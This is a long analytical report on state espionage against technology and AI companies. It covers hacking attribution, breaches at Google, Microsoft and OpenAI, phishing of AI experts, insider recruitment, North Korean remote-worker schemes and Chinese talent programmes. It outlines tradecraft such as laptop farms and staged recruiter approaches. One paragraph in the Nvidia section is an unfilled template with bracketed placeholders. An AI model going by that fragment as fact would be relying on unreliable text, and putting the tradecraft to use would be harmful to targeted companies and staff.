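Hackers' working hours give a rough idea of where they are. Microsoft noticed that the group behind a 2023 theft of government email was mostly active from Monday to Friday between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Chinese time. But Taiwan, Singapore, Western Australia and part of Siberia are in the same time zone, and hackers elsewhere can work nights.

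The choice of targets suggests a motive. Few governments other than China's would want to read Tibetan activists' email. An attack on an AI developer narrows the list of suspects much less, because almost every government, and many companies and criminals, would like to have the developer's secrets.

The best clues often come from hackers' mistakes or from secret intelligence. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that Dutch intelligence officers had broken into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group, in 2014. They could see through a security camera who went in and out of the room where the group worked. Investigators can learn things from evidence like this that they cannot learn from malware, but an agency that published it at the time would have lost access to the camera.

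### One attribution, step by step

In February 2013 Mandiant published *APT1*, a report that traced years of intrusions to one unit of the Chinese army. Mandiant first grouped the intrusions by their shared tools, servers and habits, which had appeared in break-ins at 141 organisations since 2006. These similarities were good evidence of a single well-staffed group, but they did not show where the group was.

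Mandiant inferred the group's location from logins to the servers used in its attacks. It observed 1,905 logins over two years, and in more than 97% of them the hacker used an IP address registered in Shanghai and a computer set to simplified Chinese. Someone elsewhere could have routed a few connections through Shanghai as a disguise, but keeping this up for two years would have been an elaborate trick.

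Some of the addresses were in Pudong, the district where the army's Unit 61398 had its headquarters. Millions of people live in Pudong, so this proved little by itself. But a state telecoms company had provided special fibre-optic lines for the unit, and the unit recruited people with skills in English and computer security. One of the hackers also used the name "UglyGorilla", and in 2004 someone with that name had asked on a Chinese military forum whether China had cyber troops.

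Mandiant concluded that the group was Unit 61398. The only alternative it offered was that a second secret organisation, with similar resources and the same mission, was working very close to the unit. The security analyst Jeffrey Carr objected that Mandiant had not seriously considered other suspects. China's defence ministry denied the accusation and pointed out that hackers often use other people's IP addresses.

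According to the 2014 American indictment, the five officers charged over the SolarWorld and Alcoa thefts belonged to this unit, and one of them was UglyGorilla. This supports Mandiant's conclusion, since prosecutors probably had their own sources, but China denies the charges and no trial has tested them.

### Confidence levels and what weakens them

American intelligence agencies attach a confidence level to many of their judgements. High confidence means they have good information from several sources, although they may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible but not corroborated well enough to justify high confidence. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary or the sources are doubtful. The agencies express probability separately, using "likely", for example, for a chance of 55 to 80%. Security companies use the same vocabulary but have no common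 definitions.

A confidence level applies only to the specific claim it is attached to. In July 2023 Microsoft had high confidence that the hackers who took the government email were a distinct group, but only moderate confidence that they were based in China. Saying that a group works in China's interests is a stronger claim, and saying that the MSS directs it is stronger still.

Hackers sometimes plant false clues, known as false flags. In February 2018 malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and parts of the malware resembled the work of North Korean hackers. The Russian security company Kaspersky then found that someone had forged one of the closest matches, a hidden record of the tools used to build the program. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack, which Russia denied carrying out. British and American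 agencies reported in 2019 that Turla, a group they link to Russia, had taken over the tools and servers of Iranian hackers, so a victim who relied on those clues alone would have blamed Iran.

Contractors make it harder to tell whether a state ordered an intrusion, even when investigators have identified the hackers. Chinese agencies buy services from private firms such as i-Soon, whose internal files leaked in 2024. A contractor may break in on an agency's orders, or break in first and look for a buyer afterwards.

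Investigators have often treated advanced technical skill as a sign that a state was behind an intrusion, because few others could afford it. AI is weakening that inference. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Criminals do not need the newest models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hacking operations that the company disrupted over eight months, none of which used its most capable models.

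States are adopting such tools too. On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that hackers with suspected links to China had used an AI tool called Artex to enter CIA and FBI networks. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. If a state service and three researchers can both automate much of an attack, its speed and polish are weak evidence of who was responsible.

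### Attacks on AI developers and experts

Of the four best-known incidents, the breach of OpenAI in early 2023 is the only one in which an intruder is known to have taken AI secrets. It is also the only one with no alleged link to a state. The intruder got into an internal online forum where employees discussed their work. The *New York Times*, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the intruder had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

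OpenAI's executives told their staff and board about the breach in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the intruder had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners. They also believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the breach a threat to national security.

The company published no evidence for this attribution, which also gave it a reason not to disclose the breach. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was not doing enough to stop China and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him over an alleged leak and denied that his security concerns were the reason. He was warning about what a state could do, and nothing public suggests that a state carried out this intrusion.

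In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint reported a spear phishing campaign against American AI experts in companies, universities and government. The sender asked for help with an AI tool and attached a file that would install SugarGh0st, a program for controlling a computer remotely. Fewer than ten people received the messages, and all of them seemed to be connected to one leading American AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. Proofpoint thought the sender probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI. It did not report any loss of data.

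The evidence for a Chinese link was moderate at best. SugarGh0st is a customised version of Gh0st RAT, which Chinese-speaking hackers have often used but whose source code has been public since 2008. Researchers at Cisco had earlier found traces of Chinese in SugarGh0st's files. Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with reports that the US government might restrict China's access to American AI models. This timing suggests a motive, but it could easily be a coincidence. Proofpoint named the group UNK_SweetSpecter, with the prefix it uses for groups it has not yet fully identified.

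That October, OpenAI disclosed that a group it called SweetSpecter had tried to infect its employees' computers with the same program, using emails from someone posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem. OpenAI said its filters had stopped the emails before they reached staff's work inboxes and that the attempt had failed. It suspected the group was based in China, and found that the group had also used ChatGPT to look for software flaws and get help with programming. Proofpoint and OpenAI may well have been describing the same campaign, so their reports should not count as two independent attacks.

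On 1 October 2026, Proofpoint reported another campaign, which it attributed to a group it calls TA419. In February the hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for comments on the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. From July they used the names of Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and of a former State Department economist. They invited experts to join an invented AI policy panel or to help with a Senate report on export controls, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026).

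Once they had a target in conversation, the hackers sent malware or tried to obtain a password. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* that they wanted access to the researchers' cloud accounts. The hackers approached fewer than ten people, including Alex Engler, a former White House official. News reports of the campaign do not identify anyone whose account the hackers entered.

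Proofpoint linked TA419 to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking. Proofpoint thought the hackers wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy, rather than to steal technology. The hackers impersonated an Anthropic employee, but this required only a name and a job title, so it is not evidence of a break-in at Anthropic.

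### Google and Microsoft

States have had more success against the large technology firms that build AI or run the data centres it depends on. In December 2009 Google discovered that intruders had stolen some of its intellectual property. The *New York Times* reported that the attack began when an employee in China clicked on a link in an instant message, and that the intruders took source code for Google's password system. They also tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. The same campaign targeted at least twenty other large companies.

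Google said in January 2010 that an attack on its network had come from China but did not directly accuse the government. In a cable that was later leaked, American diplomats reported a Chinese contact's claim that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, had directed the intrusion. This was second-hand information, and China's government denied any involvement. The attackers' targeting of activists is better evidence of a state's interest than their theft of code, which a criminal might also have wanted.

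In 2023 hackers obtained a digital key that Microsoft used to confirm customers' identities, and used it to forge logins to email accounts at 22 organisations. The victims included the American commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for more detailed activity records than most customers had.

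Microsoft attributed the theft to a group it calls Storm-0558. The Cyber Safety Review Board, an American government panel, concluded in 2024 that the group was affiliated with the Chinese state. The board also reported that Google's analysts had connected someone involved to the group that attacked Google in 2009. China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusation as disinformation and called the United States the world's biggest hacking empire. Chinese agencies also publicly attribute intrusions to American intelligence.

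Microsoft disclosed a second major breach in January 2024. Hackers had tried common passwords on many accounts and got into an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity. From there they reached the email of senior executives, security staff and legal staff. Microsoft attributed the breach to Midnight Blizzard, its name for Cozy Bear, the group that Dutch officers had reportedly watched on camera. The American and British governments say the group belongs to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. In 2021, the SVR's director denied a similar accusation about an intrusion through software made by the American company SolarWinds.

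Microsoft first said it had no evidence that the hackers had reached source code or AI systems. In March 2024 it reported that they had used information from the stolen emails to enter some source code repositories. This change is a good reason to treat a company's first account of its losses as provisional.

| Incident | Access gained | Known loss | Who made the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | Corporate network | Source code and other intellectual property | Google: from China |
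| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Internal discussions | Details of AI design | OpenAI: a private individual |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Customers' email | About 60,000 State Department emails, and others | Microsoft and a US government panel: a Chinese group |
| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Staff email, some source code | Emails and attached documents | Microsoft: a Russian state group |
| American AI experts, 2024 | None reported | None reported | Proofpoint: possible Chinese link |
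| OpenAI staff, 2024 | None, according to OpenAI | None, according to OpenAI | OpenAI: suspected group in China |
| AI policy experts, 2026 | None reported | None reported | Proofpoint: a group aligned with China |

### How well AI developers could resist a state

In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals who put only a modest effort into one target. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop a standard operation by a leading state service, and level 5 should stop a top-priority one. RAND thought no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that getting there would require help from the national security community.

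On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL-3). Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

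Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because an outsider can easily miss both safeguards and weaknesses. But the company had already conceded the main point in its August risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, explains that Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers.

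Anthropic lists ten safeguards for its model weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must approve access. It blacked out caveats about six of them in the public version, so readers cannot tell how large the gaps are. The company expects protecting the weights to get harder, because it is renting more computing power from providers whose security varies and because making its models harder to copy by distillation makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

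Better protection would probably slow AI companies down. Rosen recommends isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access to secrets (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures make research less convenient, and a company may fall behind if its competitors don't adopt them too. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, argues that the government should therefore require the companies to do more. OpenAI has reportedly begun hiring from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

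Unpublished research is at risk as well as model weights. On 2 December the National Security Agency warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. A spy who found a written account of those discoveries might be able to use them without copying a model.

### No confirmed theft of weights by a state

As of early December 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights. The *Financial Times* report was about the companies' vulnerability, not a known theft.

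Some similar incidents involved only the use of a model. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a digital key. The key gave them access for about two weeks to Mythos Preview, which had not yet been released to the public. They could send the model questions but, according to Anthropic, did not reach its weights. The company did not suggest that a state was involved.

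Copying several terabytes through a monitored network is hard to hide, so the lack of a confirmed case is some evidence that such thefts are rare. The evidence is not strong, because companies can miss an intrusion or fail to work out how it happened. Hackers were reportedly inside the chipmaker NXP for more than two years, and in 2024 the review board found that Microsoft still did not know how Storm-0558 had obtained its key. A developer that discovered a theft might also keep it quiet, as OpenAI did with its 2023 breach.

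## Approaches to employees and infiltration through hiring

A state that cannot get past an AI developer's network defences may still obtain the company's secrets through employees. It can have an intelligence officer offer an employee money, or it can get its own workers hired. Most publicly documented approaches to employees involve China's intelligence services, while North Korea runs by far the largest known hiring scheme.

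### How an approach develops

A covert approach usually starts with a request that is legal and easy to accept. Someone who claims to work for a consultancy, recruitment firm or university writes to an engineer offering a fee for a talk or a short report on a general topic. If the engineer delivers, more paid requests follow and gradually become more sensitive. According to the *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from NZSIS, New Zealand's security service, people often realise that the client is not genuine only after they have shared things they otherwise would not have.

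The early payments can also make it harder for an employee to stop cooperating. An engineer who has hidden a trip and a fee from her employer may fear losing her job if she reports the next request.

James Olson, a former head of counter-intelligence at the CIA, told an American jury in 2021 that all intelligence services follow the same steps to recruit people. He was testifying against Yanjun Xu, an MSS officer whose trial produced the most detailed public account of such an approach.

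### Yanjun Xu and the aviation engineers

Xu joined the MSS in 2003 and became a deputy division director in Jiangsu province, where his job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. He and his colleagues invited foreign aviation experts to give talks in China between 2013 and 2018, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024). Their targets worked for companies such as Honeywell, Boeing and the French engine maker Safran, and most had some connection to China. Xu often introduced himself as Qu Hui, a director of a provincial science association.

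Before a visit, Xu discussed the technology he wanted with specialists from state aviation companies or a university in Nanjing. The specialists met the visitor, then assessed what they had learned and whether to ask for more. While MSS officers took visitors to dinner, others hacked or copied the computers in the visitors' hotel rooms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*.

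In March 2017 a man claiming to run the Nanjing university's international office contacted David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation, through LinkedIn. Zheng, who is not the Xiaoqing Zheng convicted over turbine seals, specialised in composite fan blades, a technology no other company had managed to copy. He agreed to give a talk during a family visit to China but warned that he could not share GE's confidential information. He did not tell GE about the invitation, and before leaving he downloaded five of its confidential training files to his own computer without permission.

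Zheng met Xu in China and received $3,500 for his travel and the talk. The FBI began investigating the trip and interviewed him that November. He agreed to cooperate in return for prosecutors' promise not to charge him, and from then on the FBI controlled his communications with Xu.

In January 2018 Xu asked for information on system specifications and the design process. With GE's help, the FBI sent him a two-page document labeled proprietary. In February Xu asked for a list of all the files on Zheng's work computer. He later asked Zheng to bring the computer to Europe and to copy the files onto a portable drive. Police arrested Xu when he arrived in Belgium for the meeting that April. He was carrying $7,000 in envelopes and blank memory cards.

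A jury convicted Xu on all four counts in November 2021, and he received 20 years in prison a year later. China's foreign ministry had called the accusations a fabrication. The appeals court upheld the verdict and sentence in August 2024. President Biden granted Xu clemency that November as part of a prisoner exchange, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*. China's government said the United States had held at least three of the returned prisoners for "political purposes", the Associated Press (2024) reported.

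Xu's case provides much stronger evidence of a state's role than Linwei Ding's or Hao Zhang's, because he was an intelligence officer and investigators found messages about his work on his phones. The later requests to Zheng are less typical, since the FBI was encouraging them. The jury convicted Xu of conspiracies and attempts, so the verdict does not show that he obtained the fan-blade technology.

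In 2013 Xu directed an insider he had recruited at a French engine maker's site in China to plant malicious software on a visiting colleague's computer, hoping to use it to enter the company's network in France. He also directed Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, who sent him background reports on potential recruits.

Xu needed design files to learn how GE made its fan blades. A spy targeting an AI developer might need only a talk by one of its researchers, who could reveal a training method by answering one question from the audience.

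### False recruiters online

In November 2025 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned members of parliament about two supposed head-hunters on LinkedIn, whose profiles named them as Amanda Qiu of BR-YR Executive Search and Shirly Shen of Internship Union. Parliamentary authorities said both were approaching people on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), according to LBC. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said economists, think-tank consultants and officials had received similar approaches. China's embassy in London called the allegations "pure fabrication and malicious slander", PBS reported.

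On 3 June 2026 MI5 and its counterparts in the rest of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint bulletin about a newer method. They accused China's military intelligence services, which are separate from the MSS, of advertising false jobs and waiting for people to apply. The adverts appear on LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, according to ABC News' *Five Eyes alliance warns that China is targeting personnel*.

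The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* describes how Chinese intelligence officers pose as staff of private consultancies or recruitment firms based outside China and advertise for foreign-policy or defence analysts. They rank applicants by their likely access to sensitive information and ask them in a video interview about their government contacts. Promising candidates write a trial report. The recruiter then says the client wants more privileged material and moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. Candidates earn from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, and more for more sensitive ones.

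Job adverts are useful to spies because applicants send in their career histories and are less likely to be suspicious than people who receive an unexpected message.

China's foreign ministry called the allegations entirely fabricated and described the Five Eyes as the world's largest intelligence network. The agencies have not published the evidence behind the bulletin and did not say how many applicants had handed over anything useful. They were mainly concerned with government and military information, and CSIS's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026), a news release from Canada's intelligence service, does not mention AI companies. The same method would work on AI engineers, many of whom do consulting work and list their projects online, but the bulletin is not evidence that anyone has used it on them.

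### What AI developers teach their staff

OpenAI now warns its employees about seduction as well as false job offers. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI's briefings use past Russian operations against American diplomats as examples. In one operation, Russian agents sent women with champagne to the diplomats' hotel rooms, and later sent both women and men to find out which diplomats were vulnerable. Leading developers also tell staff to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe office whiteboards before the cleaners arrive.

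Companies are also limiting what an employee recruited by a foreign state could reach. Constantin reports that OpenAI separates public meeting rooms from private ones, and that most Meta employees cannot enter the building that houses its most advanced AI laboratory. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to look for risks among its employees. It told investors that state-backed groups might pressure employees after they join.

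Some of these measures came late. OpenAI staff had complained to the company's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Reuters spoke to five people familiar with the complaints, which included a warning that foreign governments could easily obtain sensitive information. Some staff concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Several former employees told Reuters they were not surprised when OpenAI found a recorder in a conference room, a discovery that led to Abdulrahman Alfozan's arrest.

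Nobody outside the companies can tell how well the training and monitoring work. Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious behaviour in employees' access records, but Ding uploaded files for almost a year before the company noticed.

### The Nvidia affair

In November 2026 *The New York Times*, citing anonymous officials, reported that American intelligence agencies believed the MSS had recruited Alice Huang, a businesswoman. She had been in a relationship with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI. She had also run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's chips and rents out computing power.

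The officials suspected her task was to influence Nvidia to make its advanced chips more available to China, according to the Associated Press article *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026). This is different from an accusation of stealing chip designs. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to think the company had lost any secrets.

No official has confirmed the allegation on the record. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a spy, and President Trump said he did not know if anyone had. Prosecutors have not charged her, and the Associated Press could not reach her for comment. China's government called the claim "purely unsubstantiated", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as Nvidia CEO*.

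Singapore's police had already questioned her and withheld her passport in 2025. They suspected that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, but found insufficient evidence of a crime. Because their investigation covered possible false declarations about the purchase of servers, its result neither supports nor refutes the accusation that she worked for the MSS.

[Chief executive] resigned on [date]. His resignation is weak evidence about [alleged agent], because [newspaper] had reported the night before that he had also had an affair with an executive who reported to him, which would be a serious problem for a chief executive even without foreign involvement. [News agency]'s *[article title]* ([year]) notes that the agency could not independently confirm the newspaper's reports.

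Alice Huang would have had a commercial reason to know Nvidia's chief executive whether or not she worked for the MSS. Megaspeed's assets grew about 90-fold in 2024, to almost $3 billion. American officials have been investigating the company since 2024 over allegations that it passed restricted chips to Chinese companies, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Megaspeed says that it runs a lawful business, that it found no evidence of illicit transfers, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

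Tatlow (2026) argues in *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer* that the real issue in the affair is weak export controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a similar view, saying that it did not matter to him whether Alice Huang was a spy and that he wanted to know if Nvidia had taken the export rules seriously. But the title of Tatlow's article treats the spying as a fact, which no named official has done.

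### A Russian accused of following a company's staff

Prosecutors accuse Igor D'iu, a Russian citizen, of watching employees of a Palo Alto technology firm for Russia. A grand jury indicted him in November 2026 for acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, conspiracy, stalking and identity-document fraud. Prosecutors did not name the firm, but Constantin identifies it as Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to armies and intelligence agencies.

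*Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine* (Miller, 2026) reports the allegations against D'iu. People using Telegram allegedly recruited him and sent him money and instructions. He entered the United States illegally from Mexico in the summer. His contacts told him to visit a coffee shop near the company's office, identify employees and photograph their laptops. They also allegedly told him to place his own laptop near the office so that someone could access the company's networks remotely.

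Prosecutors say D'iu looked up employees' home addresses and on 3 September followed a woman's car for nearly 30 miles. She called the police and drove to a police station, and he gave up. FBI agents later found about $18,000 in cash, two Russian passports and false American documents at his home.

The charges have not been tested in court, and when they were announced it was unclear whether D'iu had a lawyer. His contacts allegedly told him on Telegram that his work was for "the Motherland", but anyone could make that claim, so prosecutors will need better proof that the Russian government directed him.

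Prosecutors describe an operation to target and harass the staff of a company that had helped Ukraine, so even if the allegations are true, stealing AI technology may not have been the main aim. The attempts to photograph laptops and reach the network could have supported the harassment, for example by identifying more employees, or could also have been meant to collect technology.

### How North Korean workers get hired

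North Korea has sent thousands of computer specialists abroad, mostly to China and Russia, to work remotely for foreign companies under false names. Sanctions make it very difficult for the country to earn foreign currency legally, and few American employers would knowingly hire its citizens.

Some workers use stolen American names and Social Security numbers, and others rent the identity of a willing American. They then build a matching online profile, often with an altered photograph, and apply for large numbers of remote jobs. Some use AI tools to write applications and answer interview questions. Some Americans have also taken drug tests in the workers' place.

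The employer then sends a laptop to the new employee's supposed home, which is usually the address of a paid helper in the United States. The helper may keep dozens of these laptops running in what investigators call a laptop farm. The helper installs software that lets the worker control the laptop from abroad, so the employer sees an American internet connection.

The wages go into accounts opened under the borrowed identity. The helper takes a fee, and the rest moves abroad, often through Chinese bank accounts or cryptocurrency. According to a 2022 US government advisory, the North Korean state keeps up to 90% of what its overseas workers earn.

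Most of these workers do the job they are paid for, though not always well. Some also copy source code and other files. The FBI warned in January 2025 that workers had begun threatening to publish what they had copied unless their former employers paid them. In 2024, the security company Secureworks described a case in which a contractor began taking data almost as soon as he started work. After his employer dismissed him for poor performance, it received a demand for a six-figure sum in cryptocurrency.

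| American case | Companies affected | Income | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman's laptop farm in Arizona | 309 American and 2 foreign | More than $17 million | Pleaded guilty; eight and a half years in prison |
| Laptop farms in New Jersey and elsewhere | More than 100 | More than $5 million | Two American helpers pleaded guilty and received prison sentences |
| Five helpers in several states | More than 136 | More than $2.2 million | Guilty pleas announced in November 2025 |
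| Fourteen North Koreans charged in Missouri | Not stated | At least $88 million over six years | Charged in December 2024; not in custody |

Chapman's helpers and clients used 68 stolen identities, and agents found more than 90 laptops in her home. Her scheme earned an average of about $55,000 per company, less than half the typical annual salary of an American software engineer. Many of the workers probably lost their jobs within months or never earned a full salary.

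The court cases cover only part of the activity. CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies that North Korean workers had infiltrated in the year to mid-2025, over three times as many as the year before. United Nations investigators estimated in 2024 that the workers earned North Korea between $250 million and $600 million a year. The US Treasury has since put the figure for 2024 at nearly $800 million. These totals are rough, because investigators must guess how many workers they have missed and how much each one earns. North Korea has repeatedly denied American accusations of cybercrime.

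### The stolen files of an AI defence contractor

The New Jersey case is the clearest example of technology loss. Prosecutors said in June 2025 that someone abroad had used the scheme to access a laptop belonging to a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Between January and April 2024 the intruder copied technical data, some of it marked as subject to American arms-export controls.

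Copying such data is more serious than fraudulently earning a salary, because the data could help a foreign army. Prosecutors did not name the contractor, explain what the files described, or show that the files had reached a North Korean weapons programme. The American helpers' guilty pleas establish how the worker got access to the laptop, but the person who copied the files has not stood trial.

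### Money or technology

Most of the evidence suggests the main aim is money. The workers have taken jobs at television networks, carmakers and shops, which an intelligence service looking for military or AI secrets would mostly ignore. According to the Missouri indictment, managers ordered each worker to earn at least $10,000 a month. Those who stole data usually tried to ransom it back to its owner, whereas a spy would normally keep quiet so that the victim didn't learn what was taken.

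Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of these workers used Claude for nearly everything, including code and messages to colleagues, and seemed unable to do their jobs without it. Such workers would probably struggle to identify an AI developer's most valuable research, but they could copy whole folders for someone else to examine.

North Korea also wants foreign technology. In July 2024, American, British and South Korean agencies accused Andariel, a North Korean hacking group, of stealing designs for missiles, submarines and other weapons. That campaign relied on hacking rather than false employees. But a government that controls both hackers and remote workers can give the hackers a worker's login when the employer has information it wants, so a scheme designed to earn wages also creates opportunities to spy.

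AI companies are among the North Korean workers' targets. The identity-management company Okta linked about 130 false identities to more than 6,500 job interviews up to mid-2025, and noticed growing interest in AI companies from 2023. AI companies pay well and advertise many jobs, so this interest does not show that the applicants wanted AI secrets. In 2024 KnowBe4, which trains office workers to recognise online fraud, hired a North Korean as a software engineer for its internal AI team. He had passed four video interviews and a background check. His new laptop began loading malicious software as soon as it arrived, and KnowBe4 said it blocked him before he could reach any data.

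Anthropic told investors in 2026 that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more such applications. It did not say who the applicants were. Frontier developers can protect themselves fairly easily by meeting new employees in person, but they also depend on data suppliers and software contractors that hire many people remotely. An impostor would probably find it easier to get a job at one of those firms, but might see much less there than an employee of the developer would.

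## Talent programmes and academic collaboration

A state can also recruit foreign experts by openly offering them jobs. China has done this on a large scale since 2008, and its universities run joint projects with American ones. Most of this activity is legal, but some recruits have hidden their Chinese posts from their American employers, and some joint projects have involved laboratories that work for China's army.

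### How a talent programme works

CSET, the Georgetown centre that Toner leads, lists 43 national Chinese talent programmes in its *Chinese Talent Program Tracker* and found more than 200 others run by provinces and cities.

The most famous talent programme is China's Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008. The Communist Party's Organisation Department, which manages senior appointments, oversaw the plan, but universities, institutes and companies did the recruiting. A Chinese employer found a candidate abroad, agreed terms and applied to the government for funding, and officials and expert reviewers chose the winners. Foreign recruits could get housing and meal allowances, paid visits home and help with school fees, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Chip war*. The employer also had to find a job for a foreign recruit's spouse or pay an equivalent salary. A separate branch for scientists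 under 40 soon followed.

The party had hoped that leading scientists would move back full-time, but few wanted to. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) describes how officials expanded part-time posts after seeing that these were more attractive. In a sample of 501 of the first 1,500 recruits, 73.5% were part-time. A part-time recruit keeps a job and a laboratory in the United States, so two employers may both expect to own the same work.

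China stopped promoting the Thousand Talents Plan in 2018, while American investigators were looking into its members. It revived the plan two years later under a new name and format, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Japan Times (2023), which drew on more than 500 government documents and three people with knowledge of the matter. The main successor is Qiming, which the industry ministry supervises. Its recruits typically receive a signing bonus of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. Qiming covers sensitive fields such as chips, and officials do not publish its recruits' names. China's government has said that its recruitment abroad respects intellectual property.

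Local governments may now be taking over some of the publicity for talent programmes. Strider's *The PRC’s 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that Beijing's city government has proposed a "New Thousand Talents Program" for 1,000 top scientists in AI and other fields, mainly from the United States and Europe. Strider sells security intelligence to companies and universities, so it has a commercial interest in publicising such plans. Linwei Ding, whose case is described earlier, also applied to a city's scheme.

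### When a contract becomes suspect

CSET points out that joining a talent programme is not in itself a crime. A professor who teaches in Shanghai every summer breaks no rule if she has her American university's written approval and declares the post to her funders.

In 2019 a US Senate subcommittee examined contracts from China's Thousand Talents programme and found that some gave the Chinese institution rights to the recruit's discoveries or forbade the recruit to leave without the institution's permission. It also described "shadow labs" in China, which duplicated research that recruits were doing with American funding. Because the recruit directs both teams, unpublished results can reach the Chinese lab without anyone copying a file.

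Congress wrote many of these features into the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which defines a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". The definition starts with some form of payment. NBER's *Definition of MFTRPs According to the Chips & Science Act of 2022* reproduces the wording, which covers cash, research funding, free travel and even honorary titles, and applies to companies based in the foreign country as well as its government. The arrangement must also involve at least one of nine things, which Northwestern University's *Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program* summarises:

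- transferring intellectual property or other non-public information without permission
- having to recruit other researchers or trainees to the programme
- setting up a laboratory or accepting a post abroad in breach of the terms of a federal grant
- being unable to end the contract
- taking on work that duplicates a federal grant or leaves too little time for it
- having to obtain research money from the foreign government
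- leaving the American university or funder out of the acknowledgements
- keeping the arrangement secret from them
- having a conflict of interest, or a conflict between commitments to two employers

Finally, the law treats a programme as malign only if its sponsor is in a "country of concern" (currently China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), so an identical contract with a French university would not count.

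According to the University of California's *Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs (MFTRP)*, researchers who apply for federal money must certify that they do not belong to such a programme, and recertify every year while the grant lasts. Members lose access to the money, and anyone who lies about membership also risks prosecution, as Charles Lieber's case had already shown.

Secrecy is the most ambiguous of the nine features. A recruit may hide a contract because it requires her to hand over her employer's results, or because she has seen colleagues lose their jobs over similar contracts. CSET reports that Chinese authorities responded to American scrutiny with a gag order on the Thousand Talents Plan. The order protected recruits whether or not they had done anything wrong, and it left American universities with fewer public lists to check their staff against.

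### Who returned and what they achieved

The best evidence on what China gains from its spending on talent programmes concerns the Young Thousand Talents programme, which recruits younger scientists. *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023) compared the recruits' publications with those of similar scientists who stayed abroad. The recruits were very able, but as a group they had weaker publication records before their return than the top category of scientists. Some of the strongest candidates turned down the places they were offered. Nearly all the recruits were Chinese, according to Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*.

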